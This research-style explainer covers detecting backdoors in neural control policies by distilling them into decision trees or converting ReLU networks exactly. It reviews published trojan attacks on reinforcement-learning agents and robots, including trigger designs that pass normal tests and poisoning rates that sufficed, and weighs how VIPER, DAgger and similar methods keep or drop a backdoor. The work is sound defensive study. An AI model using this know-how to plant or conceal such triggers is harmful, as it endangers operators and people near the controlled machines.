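# Distilling neural control policies into readable surrogates to find backdoors

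## What is a backdoored control policy, and what could a readable copy of it show?

A control policy, or controller, is a function that turns a machine's current sensor readings into a command for that machine. A thermostat contains a simple one that an engineer wrote by hand. In a neural control policy, the function is a neural network whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set by a training algorithm. Nobody can tell from looking at the weights what the network will command in a given situation, so a backdoor can go unnoticed. A backdoor, often called a trojan, is hidden behavior that someone planted on purpose and that the policy shows only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present in its inputs.

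One proposed check is to copy the network into a form people can read, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the readings) or a short program. An inspector then reads the copy for odd rules and examines situations where the copy and the network give different commands. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a backdoored control policy to find the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in control policies and, in separate work, made readable copies of control policies, so any argument for the check has to combine the two bodies of work.

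### A pump and its controller

Control engineers call the equipment the plant and the full set of current readings the state. In an invented example, a pump drains a tank. The pump's controller reads the tank level (0 to 10 m) and the pressure at the pump's inlet (0 to 10 bar). It sets the pump speed to 0.1 times the level, on a scale from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). At a level of 6 m, the command is 0.6, whatever the pressure.

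Each command changes the plant and so affects its next state. If the pump at 0.6 removes water faster than it flows in, the level drops, the next reading is lower and the pump slows down. This cycle from reading to command to plant and back to reading is called the closed loop. It matters for testing because it limits a plant in normal service to only some of the possible combinations of readings, called its operating states. A pump that holds its tank between 4 and 6 m may go for years without a reading of 9 m.

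Suppose someone has planted a backdoor. The controller still sets the speed to 0.1 times the level, except that it stops the pump when the level is between 7.0 and 7.2 m and the pressure is between 3.0 and 3.2 bar. At 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, it commands 0 instead of the clean controller's 0.71. A backdoor's trigger region is the set of states in which it is active, here a square covering 0.04% of the full range of readings. The harm also depends on the closed loop. With the pump stopped, the level climbs past 7.2 m, the pump restarts, the level falls back and the pump stops again. If the pressure stayed near 3.1 bar, the pump could keep switching on and off for hours.

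### How a policy with a backdoor passes its tests

An engineer can write the control rule for a pump by hand, but a rule for a walking robot is much harder to write, so developers often use reinforcement learning. The training algorithm lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights toward commands that led to a higher total reward. This total, called the return, is also the usual test score. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has no simulator and learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, commands and rewards.

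An attacker can exploit both routes. If the trigger appears in a small share of the training states, and the harmful command earns the highest return in those states, the algorithm will favor that command there, just as it favors good commands elsewhere. In all other states the policy learns its ordinary job. Tests of that job measure the return over states without the trigger, where a backdoored policy and a clean one behave alike. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending such policies, defines a backdoored policy as one that approximates a clean policy on trigger-free inputs and shifts toward the attacker's target behavior on triggered ones. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who deploys a policy that performs well enough to pass testing and misbehaves at runtime once the trigger is active.

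Two papers from early 2019, *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* and *TrojDRL*, each claimed the first backdoor in an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. In the *TrojDRL* experiments on Atari video games, poisoning only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for a targeted attack. With the trigger on screen, the backdoored Breakout agent lost a life after 24 frames on average, compared with 723 for a clean agent shown the same trigger.

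*TrojDRL* assumed an attacker who could manipulate the rewards. In Daze, the attack that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker is the simulator's developer and can neither change nor observe the victim's rewards. They prove that, if acting at random is never the best policy for the task, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is also optimal for the original task and gives the attacker's chosen command in every triggered state. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the measured results matter more than the proof. They put the trigger into 1% of training steps for three simulated robots and counted an attack as successful when every component of the command came within 0.2 of the attacker's target.

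Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured success on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera and lidar (a laser range scanner). Their trigger, a printed patch on the floor, could affect the camera image but not the lidar readings.

| Task | Normal score, clean policy | Normal score, backdoored policy | Attack success with trigger |
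|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, simulated (Rathbun and colleagues) | 1,736 | 1,628 | 92.4% |
| Hopper, simulated (Rathbun and colleagues) | 2,085 | 2,322 | 94.1% |
| Reacher, simulated (Rathbun and colleagues) | −5.4 | −5.1 | 98.5% |
| TurtleBot3 navigation, physical (Huang and colleagues) | 91.1% of goals reached | 89.1% of goals reached | 83.5% |

The backdoored Half Cheetah scored 6% below the clean one, a gap of about one standard deviation between training runs, and the backdoored Hopper scored higher than the clean one. Nobody could identify the backdoored policies from these scores. Daze also worked on real hardware, where one robot accelerated through an intersection into a collision and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying, but these demonstrations don't give a success rate. On the physical TurtleBot3, three earlier attack methods succeeded in only 21% to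 57% of trials under the same conditions.

Poisoned datasets give similar results. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, altered at most 5% of the records in standard robot datasets and report high attack success with normal performance intact, even against training algorithms that discourage commands unlike those in the data. In *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker contributes records to a shared dataset and later asks the provider to delete some of them, as a privacy law might allow. In most of the settings tested, the trigger has little effect before the deletion and a pronounced effect after it, though in one setting it already cut the return by 26% beforehand. A readable copy of the policy made before the deletion would describe a network that is no longer in use, so an inspector would have to make a new copy after every update.

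In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) explain that smaller organizations lack the resources to train a good policy, so they use policies trained by larger ones, even if they can't vouch for the source. The defender in their paper has the trained network, including its weights, and an untampered copy of the environment, but knows nothing about the trigger. An inspector with a readable copy would start from about the same position. Ordinary testing doesn't help distinguish a backdoored policy from a clean one. In the paper's grid-world experiment, the clean and backdoored agents both had a success rate of about 95% over 1,000 episodes without the trigger.

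### Triggers outside the normal range and inside it

A trigger must be something that seldom or never occurs in normal operation, or ordinary tests would expose the backdoor. Whether it occurs seldom or never makes a large difference to anyone who wants to copy the policy. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) formally defines a "simple" trigger as a pattern outside the set of all observations that the environment can produce, and an "in-distribution" trigger as a pattern inside that set. More plainly, these are out-of-range and in-range triggers. A pump controller that misbehaves at a pressure reading of 25 bar, on a plant that never exceeds 10, has an out-of-range trigger. The pump controller described above, which stops at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, has an in-range trigger, provided that the plant can reach that state.

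Daze uses only out-of-range triggers, because Rathbun and colleagues define triggered states as disjoint from normal ones. In their three simulated-robot tasks, the trigger is an artificial flag added to the end of the list of readings. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it is an easy case for an inspector, because an engineer reading the list of inputs would wonder what the extra one was for. *UNIDOOR* (2025) uses both in-range and out-of-range triggers in its classic control exercises, whose states are short lists of numbers much like the pump's. One trigger sets a cart's speed reading to 100, far beyond anything the balancing task produces. Another sets a pendulum's rotation speed to 8, the top of its permitted range.

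The same contrast appears in TrojAI, a multi-year program on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several families of reinforcement-learning agents that the evaluation team built. In LavaWorld, an agent must cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding lethal lava squares. It perceives nearby squares as an array of small whole numbers, and the trigger rescales those numbers into values that the game never generates. In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava is placed at random and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can appear by chance but rarely does. An agent with the backdoor heads for the goal until it sees a cross, then walks into the lava. In an earlier version of this experiment, Ashcraft and Karra's agent reached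 the goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it.

TrojAI's agents in Safety Gymnasium, a physics simulator, resemble an industrial controller more closely, because both their sensor readings and their commands are continuous numbers. A wheeled vehicle has to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. Its lidar measures the direction and distance of everything around it, including some harmless objects that wander about. When these objects move into particular positions around the vehicle, flanking or tailing it, the vehicle pursues the obstacle instead of the target, even though no individual lidar reading is unusual.

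In-range triggers are arguably the more realistic threat. Reese and colleagues argue that an attacker in the field probably could not alter the signal between a sensor and the network, which the LavaWorld trigger requires, but could drive two cars alongside a vehicle. *BLAST* (2025) mentions an earlier in-range attack on a learned traffic controller, in which a specific combination of vehicle positions and speeds triggered a braking command that could cause a crash or a traffic jam.

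They are also harder to filter out. A check that rejects any pressure above 10 bar blocks the 25-bar trigger, even if the engineer who installs it doesn't know that a backdoor exists, but it lets the 3.1-bar trigger through. Vyas and colleagues saw a more elaborate filter fail in the same way. The filter strips unfamiliar components out of the game image, and it removed an obvious white square from the corner of the Breakout screen. But when the trigger was a single tile missing from the game's wall, the filter left the gap in place and the backdoor still worked.

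Some triggers fall between the two kinds. Zhao and colleagues chose triggers in which each reading is within its normal range but the combination breaks the usual relation between readings. If the pump's inlet pressure always rose with the tank level, a full tank with almost no inlet pressure would be such a state. The missing tile is similar, since the game screen looks normal but the game's rules never produce it.

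Which triggers a copying method can encounter depends on where its examples come from. If the copy learns only from operating states, its examples will never include an out-of-range trigger or an impossible combination, however long the plant runs, though a long enough run may include a few examples of an in-range trigger. Feeding the network artificial states from anywhere in the normal range of each reading can produce both impossible and rare combinations, but these may occupy so little of the range that the samples miss them. A reading of 25 bar will appear only if somebody also samples beyond the sensor's range.

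### A trojan in a mobile robot

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built an in-range trigger into the controller of a simulated two-wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop. The controller is a small network with five inputs (the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and the two coordinates of its goal) and two outputs, the speeds of the left and right wheels. A second, smaller network runs alongside it, taking the same inputs and outputting a number that multiplies both wheel speeds. A multiplier of 1 leaves the speeds unchanged. Younesi and colleagues trained the second network to output 0 when the robot is in a 20 by 20 cm square at the charging station, which stops the robot. In another version, the network outputs 10 there, which makes the robot lurch forward.

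They measured the attack by the average deviation of the multiplier from its normal value, scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect. In the stopping version, the deviation was 0.901 inside the square and 0.011 outside it. The robot followed its route normally and then stopped about 9 cm short of the charging point, which a technician could easily mistake for an ordinary malfunction.

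The accelerating version gave 0.925 inside the square and 0.034 outside. The multiplier in this version ranges from 1 to 10, so 0.034 means it is off by about 0.3 on average on the part of the route where the trojan is supposed to do nothing. The multiplier stays close to 1 for most of the route, so the error probably comes from steps near the edge of the square. If so, the real trigger region is somewhat larger than the one the designers drew, with a less sharp boundary, and is a little easier to enter by accident.

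The robot's backdoor is easier to find than one planted by poisoning a policy's training. The attacker adds the second network at deployment, for instance through a malicious software update, without changing the main network's weights. Reese and colleagues consider changes to a network's architecture comparatively easy to discover, since the buyer can check the structure on delivery. The robot also enters the trigger square whenever it needs to charge, so an acceptance test that included one charging trip would set off the backdoor.

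At the end of their introduction, Younesi and colleagues note that an attacker could get much the same effect with an explicit rule in the robot's software, but that a code audit would find such a rule more easily because the malicious logic would be visible. In a neural network, the rule is spread across the weights, where it is harder to find. If someone could turn the network back into rules, an auditor could look for the malicious logic by reading them. Younesi and colleagues did not try this, and it is an open question whether the harmful rule would survive the conversion.

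### Reading the copy, or comparing it with the network

The readable copy is called a surrogate, and the network it imitates is called the teacher network. Distillation produces the surrogate by collecting states, recording what the teacher commands in each, and fitting a simple model to these state-command pairs. A perfect surrogate of the backdoored pump controller would be a four-line program.

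```
if 7.0 <= level <= 7.2 and 3.0 <= pressure <= 3.2:
    speed = 0
else:
    speed = 0.1 * level
```

An inspector can use a surrogate by reading its rules. Here the opening condition stands out because there is no hydraulic reason for a pump to stop at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar but run at 7.3 m. An engineer who knows the plant would want to know where the rule came from. It could be sabotage, but networks can also acquire such quirks by accident.

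If distillation never collected a state from the trigger region, however, the surrogate would consist only of the last line, speed equals 0.1 times level, and would look like a sensible controller. An inspector could still compare the surrogate with the network. At 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, the surrogate gives 0.71 and the network gives 0. A disagreement is a state in which the two give different commands, or commands that differ by more than a stated tolerance if commands are continuous. This disagreement leads to the backdoor, but the inspector would find it only by running the network on a state in that small square.

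The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of tested states in which the surrogate and teacher give the same command or, for continuous commands, the average difference between them. The result depends on which states the tester picks. The one-line pump surrogate agrees with the network in every state outside the trigger region and in none inside it. Trigger-region fidelity, measured only on states inside that region, would reveal the disagreement, but only a researcher who planted the backdoor or has already found it knows which states to test.

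A surrogate of this form cannot represent some backdoors. *BehaviorGuard* distinguishes instant triggers, which take a single time step, from sequential ones, which unfold over several. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a detection method that searches for triggers by planning ahead, includes simulated walking robots whose trigger is a sequence of movements. TrojAI built agents with an internal memory that have to remember a color pattern on a wall after it has passed out of view. A decision tree that maps only the current readings to a command cannot represent this kind of history. An inspector would have to add past readings to the state before distilling, and each added reading enlarges the space of possible triggers.

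## How is a decision tree extracted from a neural control policy?

The questions in a decision tree lead to end points called leaves, each of which holds a command. The standard algorithm for fitting such a tree to the teacher's state-command pairs dates from the 1980s. Most later research concerns which states to collect and how much weight to give each one, and those choices also determine whether a backdoor ends up in the tree.

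### Growing a tree by greedy splitting

The standard algorithm is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It starts with all the examples in one group and tries every test that compares a single reading with a threshold. It uses the test that best separates the commands to split the group in two, then repeats the search within each new group until every group contains only one command or the tree reaches a size limit. CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each point and never revises an earlier one.

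The score used to choose a split matters for rare commands. The obvious score is the drop in wrong labels when each group is labeled with its most common command. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that a score of this kind can be zero for every possible split, which makes the choice arbitrary.

A backdoor can produce this situation. Suppose the pump from the earlier example had only two commands, run and stop, and normally stopped below 2 m. On an even grid of 10,000 states, the first split separates out the 2,000 states below 2 m, which all have the command "stop". Of the 8,000 states above 2 m, only the 4 in the trigger region have that command. No single threshold divides these 8,000 states so that "stop" is the majority in either group, so no further split reduces the number of errors.

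For this reason, tree-growing programs often use entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, which can fall even when the majority stays the same. In the pump example, the best next split is at a pressure of 3.2 bar and lowers the entropy from 0.0062 to 0.0054 bits. The drop is small but above zero, and three more splits isolate the four states. The harmful rule then appears in the tree, five tests down from the top.

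A size limit could still keep the trigger out of the tree. A tree needs up to two tests for each reading the trigger involves, one for each end of the range, so a trigger on five readings can take ten levels. Researchers who want readable trees often limit them to three or six levels.

### Why copying the teacher's own runs fails

The simplest way to collect examples is to run the teacher network and record its states and commands, a method called behavior cloning. This works well when the tree encounters the same states as the teacher, but in the closed loop, one wrong command can put the tree in a state that the teacher never visits. The tree has no examples from there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

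Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the states that the teacher visits, T the number of steps in a run, and J the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

and in some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of T. With an error rate of 0.1% and runs of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1,000, the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. They also cite an example in which each prediction takes the previous one as input. For the same error rate and run length, its formula gives about 284 mistakes per run, compared with 1 if mistakes didn't compound.

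Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round is ordinary behavior cloning. In each later round, the current copy controls the plant, and the teacher labels every state the copy visits with the command the teacher would have given there. The algorithm then fits a new copy to the examples from all rounds, and at the end it keeps the copy that does best in validation. The teacher can take over for some steps in early rounds, but the simplest version, which gives the copy full control after the first round, often performed best in their experiments.

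After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in states the copies themselves visit and u is the most a single wrong command can add to the cost of the rest of the run. u is small if the teacher could recover from a mistake within a few steps. But if one mistake ruins the run, as when a robot falls over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

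DAgger collects the teacher's commands in some states that the teacher would never enter by itself. This can help an inspector, because those states could include a trigger. They would include one only by chance, though, because nothing in the procedure steers the copy toward unusual states.

### VIPER, line by line

DAgger counts every wrong command equally. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that gives some errors more weight than others. They wanted trees small enough for software to prove safety properties about them, and were not looking for backdoors. Most later work on tree extraction uses VIPER as a baseline.

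VIPER uses the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from giving command a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the total to expect from following the teacher right away. In plain words, the algorithm is:

```
data = empty
tree[0] = teacher
for i = 1 to N:
    run tree[i-1] for M episodes and record the states
    label each state with the teacher's command
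    add the labeled states to data
    draw a sample from data, in proportion to weight(s)
    fit tree[i] to the sample with CART
return the best of tree[1] ... tree[N]
```

The first pass runs the teacher itself, because no tree exists yet. From the second pass on, the previous tree controls the plant and the teacher only supplies labels, as in DAgger. The data from all passes stay in one pool. The new step is the weighted draw, where the weight of a state is

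weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all commands a

This weight is the difference in reward between following the teacher and giving the worst possible command in that state. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push loses all later reward, so the weight is large. The weight is close to zero when the pole is upright and still, because either push will do. States with large weights appear more often in the sample, so CART uses more of its splits on them. The last line chooses the best tree by cross-validation because later trees aren't always better than earlier ones.

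The accompanying bound is J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε, plus a term that grows very slowly, where ε is now the weighted training error. The bound no longer needs the factor u because the weights already account for how much each mistake adds to the total cost. For a copy that is accurate in the critical states, the bound therefore grows linearly with T, not quadratically. The proof covers a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, and requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the bound motivates VIPER but isn't proven for it. The bound also covers only the total cost of runs from the normal starting state, so a tree that left out the backdoor entirely could satisfy it.

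Bastani and colleagues give an example in which selecting by plain accuracy picks the worse copy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left to a hatch just before the end and goes down through it, for a reward of T. One copy always walks left. It agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the hatch, so it misses the hatch and earns nothing. The other copy always walks right. It disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns slightly less than T at the right end. With T set to 300, plain accuracy is 99.7% for the first copy and 0.3% for the second. Selecting by the weighted error picks the second copy.

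The weighted error is the right measure if the tree will replace the teacher as the controller. But neither copy would help an inspector much, because the first omits the one state that matters and the inspector could learn almost nothing about the teacher from the second.

### How large the trees are

VIPER's trees did about as well as the networks they copied, but the trees varied enormously in size. The node counts below include both tests and leaves.

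| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The cart-pole tree is a single test with two outcomes, so it is easy to read. The Half Cheetah tree has nearly 10,000 nodes, too many for a person to read from start to finish. On Atari Pong, the weighting greatly reduced the number of nodes needed. VIPER scored 20 out of 21 with 127 nodes, while DAgger needed 3,459 nodes for the same score and 7,967 for a perfect one.

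The Atari Pong teacher works from the game image, while its tree reads seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. Those numbers are enough to play Pong, but the *TrojDRL* triggers described earlier appear on the game screen. A tree that reads only positions and speeds cannot test for them, so an inspector reading the tree would miss them. If such a trigger were in the training data, identical readings would be paired with different commands, and the fitting procedure would treat the harmful commands as noise.

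A tree can also have faults of its own. When Bastani and colleagues checked the toy Pong tree with a logical solver, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball, a fault the original network didn't have. An odd rule in a tree is therefore a reason to test the network in the same state, but not yet evidence against the network.

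### What the weighting does with a backdoored teacher

What follows is inference from the algorithm's definitions, not a measured result. The answer depends on where the Q-values come from.

The Q-values may come from the poisoned training itself. In that case, the harmful command has the highest Q-value in triggered states because the attacker set the rewards to produce that result. If the other commands have much lower Q-values in those states, VIPER gives the states large weights and so prioritizes copying the backdoor more than DAgger would.

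An inspector who has only the network might instead estimate new Q-values in a clean simulator with the true rewards, but this could remove the backdoor from the copy. V(s) is the value of the teacher's own command, so a state's weight is zero if the teacher gives the command with the lowest Q-value there. A command that an attacker chose to cause harm may well have the lowest Q-value. VIPER would then never sample those states for training, even if the runs had collected thousands of them.

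Many reinforcement-learning algorithms produce a probability for each command but no Q-values, so for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then depends on how confident the teacher is. Suppose the two-command pump controller gives its preferred command a probability of 90% in ordinary states and 99.9% in triggered ones. The weights are 2.2 and 6.9, so 4 triggered states among 10,000 would rise from 0.04% to 0.13% of the training sample. That increase could be enough to get the harmful rule into a tree of a given size. If the teacher is equally confident everywhere, the weighting makes no difference.

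*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline, has a similar substitute. It weights each state by the margin between the teacher's two highest-scoring commands, so the same reasoning applies.

These weights can't help if no run collected a triggered state, because they only change how often states already in the data are drawn. In a closed loop, the controller's actions affect how many triggered states a run collects. The backdoored pump controller keeps returning to its trigger region, so one entry in the first pass could yield hundreds of examples. A backdoor that crashes a robot ends the run after a few. In later passes the tree is in control. If it lacks the harmful rule, it may cross the trigger region quickly, but the teacher still labels the few states it visits there.

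The last line of the algorithm can also make a backdoor harder for the inspector to find. If validation picks the tree with the highest reward, and some of the validation runs enter the trigger region, a tree that has copied the backdoor will probably earn less reward than one that hasn't, and so won't be selected.

### Other choices of states and objectives

Li and colleagues object that DAgger and VIPER add states to the data that the teacher might never encounter but that still affect the tree's structure. Their method, Dpic, uses only the teacher's runs and changes what CART optimizes. It penalizes each command by the reward it is expected to lose, whereas VIPER treats all wrong commands in a state alike. One version also penalizes any disagreement with the teacher, because Dpic needs larger trees without this penalty.

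On Atari Pong, with trees of limited size, Dpic performed about as well as standard VIPER, and its trees visited states closer to the teacher's (a distance of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for VIPER). VIPER confined to the teacher's runs scored only −7.6, compared with 21 for the standard version. Dpic helps an inspector because it uses no splits on states outside the teacher's experience, but this also removes any chance of finding a trigger when a tree reaches such states.

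Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, also trained trees to copy the teacher's runs. Each node in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the readings and turns it into a probability of taking the right branch, so the boundaries between commands can be slanted and gradual. Their main test was mountain car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. A soft tree of depth 5 came close to the network's reward with 190 adjustable numbers, against the network's 1,419. Ordinary trees needed a depth of 7 and 330 numbers to match the network. The soft tree is smaller but harder to read, because each of its tests uses every reading.

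About 80% agreement with the network over the whole range of states was enough to match its reward, so a good reward is poor evidence that a tree copies the network faithfully. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a two-part arm, trees with one decision node outscored the network they were supposed to copy, averaging about −79 in the best case against the network's −102.

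Dahlin and colleagues also balanced their data so that each command appeared equally often. They did this for reasons unrelated to backdoors, but it could help expose some backdoors. If a pump almost never stops in normal service but a backdoor makes it stop, balancing would greatly increase the share of the few triggered states in the data. It would not help expose a backdoor whose harmful command is also common in normal service.

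*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. It grows all the agents' trees together, level by level, and predicts what each finished tree will do. It drops a training example if too few of the trees are likely to match their teachers on it, on the grounds that one agent's correct move is of little use when its teammates get theirs wrong. With trees at most six levels deep, replacing one agent's network with its tree kept more than 75% of the team's performance in all three test environments. However, the filter is a risk for backdoor detection. Small trees are most likely to be wrong in rare states, so triggered states could be among the first it drops.

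Other researchers search for a tree directly instead of copying a neural policy. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) used an optimization solver to search for the depth-3 tree with the highest reward on each of 13 small tasks, and compared it with a VIPER tree of the same depth. The scores run from 0 for random behavior to 1 for the best possible policy of any size.

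| Task | VIPER | Solver, two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 grid | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The solver's trees were at least as good on 11 of the 13 tasks, so VIPER's trees are often not the best for their size. The XOR task is hard for greedy splitting because the right command depends on two readings jointly, and neither is very informative alone. On the frozen lake, where an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, the problem came from imitating the teacher. VIPER used some of its eight leaves on the right side of the grid, where the optimal teacher often goes but the simple tree never does, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the left.

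The solver needs a complete model of the task and a finite list of states, and it ran out of time on six of the tasks. More importantly for an inspector, it never uses the teacher, so its tree can't contain the teacher's backdoor. CUSTARD, introduced in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), doesn't use a teacher either. It trains a network whose behavior is always equivalent to a decision tree. Topin and colleagues argue that fitted trees can be far worse than their teachers and grow large because of "unnecessary intricacies" in the original policy. A backdoor is one of those intricacies, and an inspector would want the tree to keep it.

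Vos and Verwer also tested dtcontrol, a tool that reproduces a teacher's command in every state on a finite list. Its tree for a three-dimensional navigation task had 68 decision nodes, while the solver's tree performed equally well with 7. If the list covered the trigger region, a tree built this way would have to include the backdoor, but the inspector would have a larger tree to search.

### When commands are continuous

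Most of these experiments use a short list of commands, such as left and right. But pump speeds and motor torques are continuous, so CART has to fit numbers instead of categories. It usually chooses splits that reduce the average squared error and puts a single constant in each leaf. The tree then needs many leaves to approximate a smooth control rule, which helps explain the size of the Half Cheetah tree.

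The tree also has to divide its splits between refining the staircase and isolating the backdoor. For the original pump rule, 0.1 times the level, a staircase of 20 equal steps has an average squared error of about 0.0002 over an even grid of states. Ignoring the trigger region adds about the same amount (0.71 squared, times 0.04% of states). Until the tree has about 20 steps, the staircase therefore accounts for more of the error than the backdoor does, and CART can reduce the total error more by refining the staircase.

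Leaves that contain a linear formula avoid this problem. A single leaf can hold "0.1 times the level" exactly, so the only remaining error comes from the trigger region. Bastani and colleagues used such leaves for a version of cart-pole with continuous force. Their three-node tree, trained to imitate a conventional optimal controller rather than a neural network, got the full reward of 200. Many neural networks are piecewise-linear, which makes the exact conversions in the next section possible.

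VIPER's weight is also harder to compute here because there is no finite list of commands to search for the lowest Q-value. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as unsuited to high-dimensional or continuous control. The Half Cheetah tree kept 96% of the network's reward, so extraction is possible in such tasks, but the tree is too large to read.

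### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tries to get more reward out of a readable policy, some of it by moving away from imitation. *SPOT* (2025) argues that the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network, so copying the network can be counterproductive. *DiPRL* (2026) trains a short program directly and reports VIPER's results on the same tasks. VIPER matched its teacher on cart-pole but scored 0.55 against the teacher's 0.97 on DoorKey, a puzzle with a key and a locked door, and 164 against 283 on a lunar landing task. Gaps of this size also make inspection harder, because a tree that differs from its teacher in many ordinary states produces many disagreements unrelated to a backdoor.

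Using several trees can narrow the gap. MoËT, an older extension of VIPER, trains different trees for different parts of the state space and combines them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT beats VIPER on fidelity and reward, but Milani and colleagues considered the difference too small to justify a more complicated policy. An inspector searching for backdoors might reasonably accept the complication, since fidelity matters more to them than to someone who plans to deploy the tree.

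*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distills networks into trees, then cuts branches to make the trees easier to read. A branch that applies to 4 states in 10,000 would be an obvious candidate for removal.

The tree's tests can also be improved. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that teachers often separate their commands along slanted lines, which an ordinary tree can only approximate in small steps. Its method, INTERPRETER, lets a test compare two readings and converts the finished tree into a Python program. Such comparisons would suit triggers that break the usual relation between two readings, such as a full tank with almost no inlet pressure. One test of level minus pressure could pick out much of that region, while an ordinary tree would need several tests.

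*From Black Box to Executable Logic* turns policies into ordered lists of logical rules. On DoorKey, it fits its baseline decision trees once to the objects' absolute coordinates and once to their positions relative to the agent, to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the algorithm. The choice of inputs also affects which backdoors a tree can show. If the trigger is a particular grid square, a tree that reads only relative positions may be unable to express it, however many states the inspector collects.

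## When can a network be rewritten exactly as linear pieces or as a program?

If a network's hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), an inspector can calculate every rule in the copy directly from the weights, without collecting any examples. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

### How ReLU units divide up the readings

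Here is another invented pump controller, small enough to work through by hand. It has two ReLU units, A and B.

```
A = max(0, level - 2)
B = max(0, level - pressure - 8)
speed = 0.125 * A - 0.5 * B
```

On a chart of level against pressure, each unit switches on along a straight line. A switches on at a level of 2 m, and B switches on where the level in meters exceeds the pressure in bar by 8. Away from those lines, each unit contributes either nothing or a fixed linear formula, so the speed is also linear. Two units that can each be on or off give four combinations, called activation patterns.

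| A | B | Region | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | level up to 2 | 0 |
| on | off | level above 2, level − pressure up to 8 | 0.125 × level − 0.25 |
| on | on | level − pressure above 8 | 3.75 − 0.375 × level + 0.5 × pressure |
| off | on | none | – |

The last pattern can't occur, because at a level of 2 m or less, B would need a pressure below −6 bar. With B off, the table describes a sensible controller that starts the pump at 2 m and speeds it up as the tank fills. With both units on, the pump slows as the tank fills and stops at 10 m and 0 bar. This is a backdoor triggered by a nearly full tank with almost no inlet pressure, a combination the plant may never produce. The table still shows it because it is derived from the weights, not from recorded runs.

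*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) describes the general case for ReLU networks. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. Each pattern that can occur defines a flat-sided region of inputs where the whole network is one linear formula. The paper's example controller has two inputs and ten units, but the region around the plant's target state has only four sides because the other inequalities that define it are redundant. An engineer can use textbook control theory to check whether the formula in that region will make the plant settle at its target.

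Karg and Lucia also adjust the weights of the output layer to improve control near the target. This doesn't move any region's boundary, since the boundaries depend only on the hidden layers. An attacker's changes to the output layer would also leave the boundaries in place, so an inspector has to read the formulas as well as the map of regions.

### Converting the network into a tree

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for controllers that score each command in a list and output the one with the highest score. The algorithm starts with the full range of readings as a single region.

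```
convert(region):
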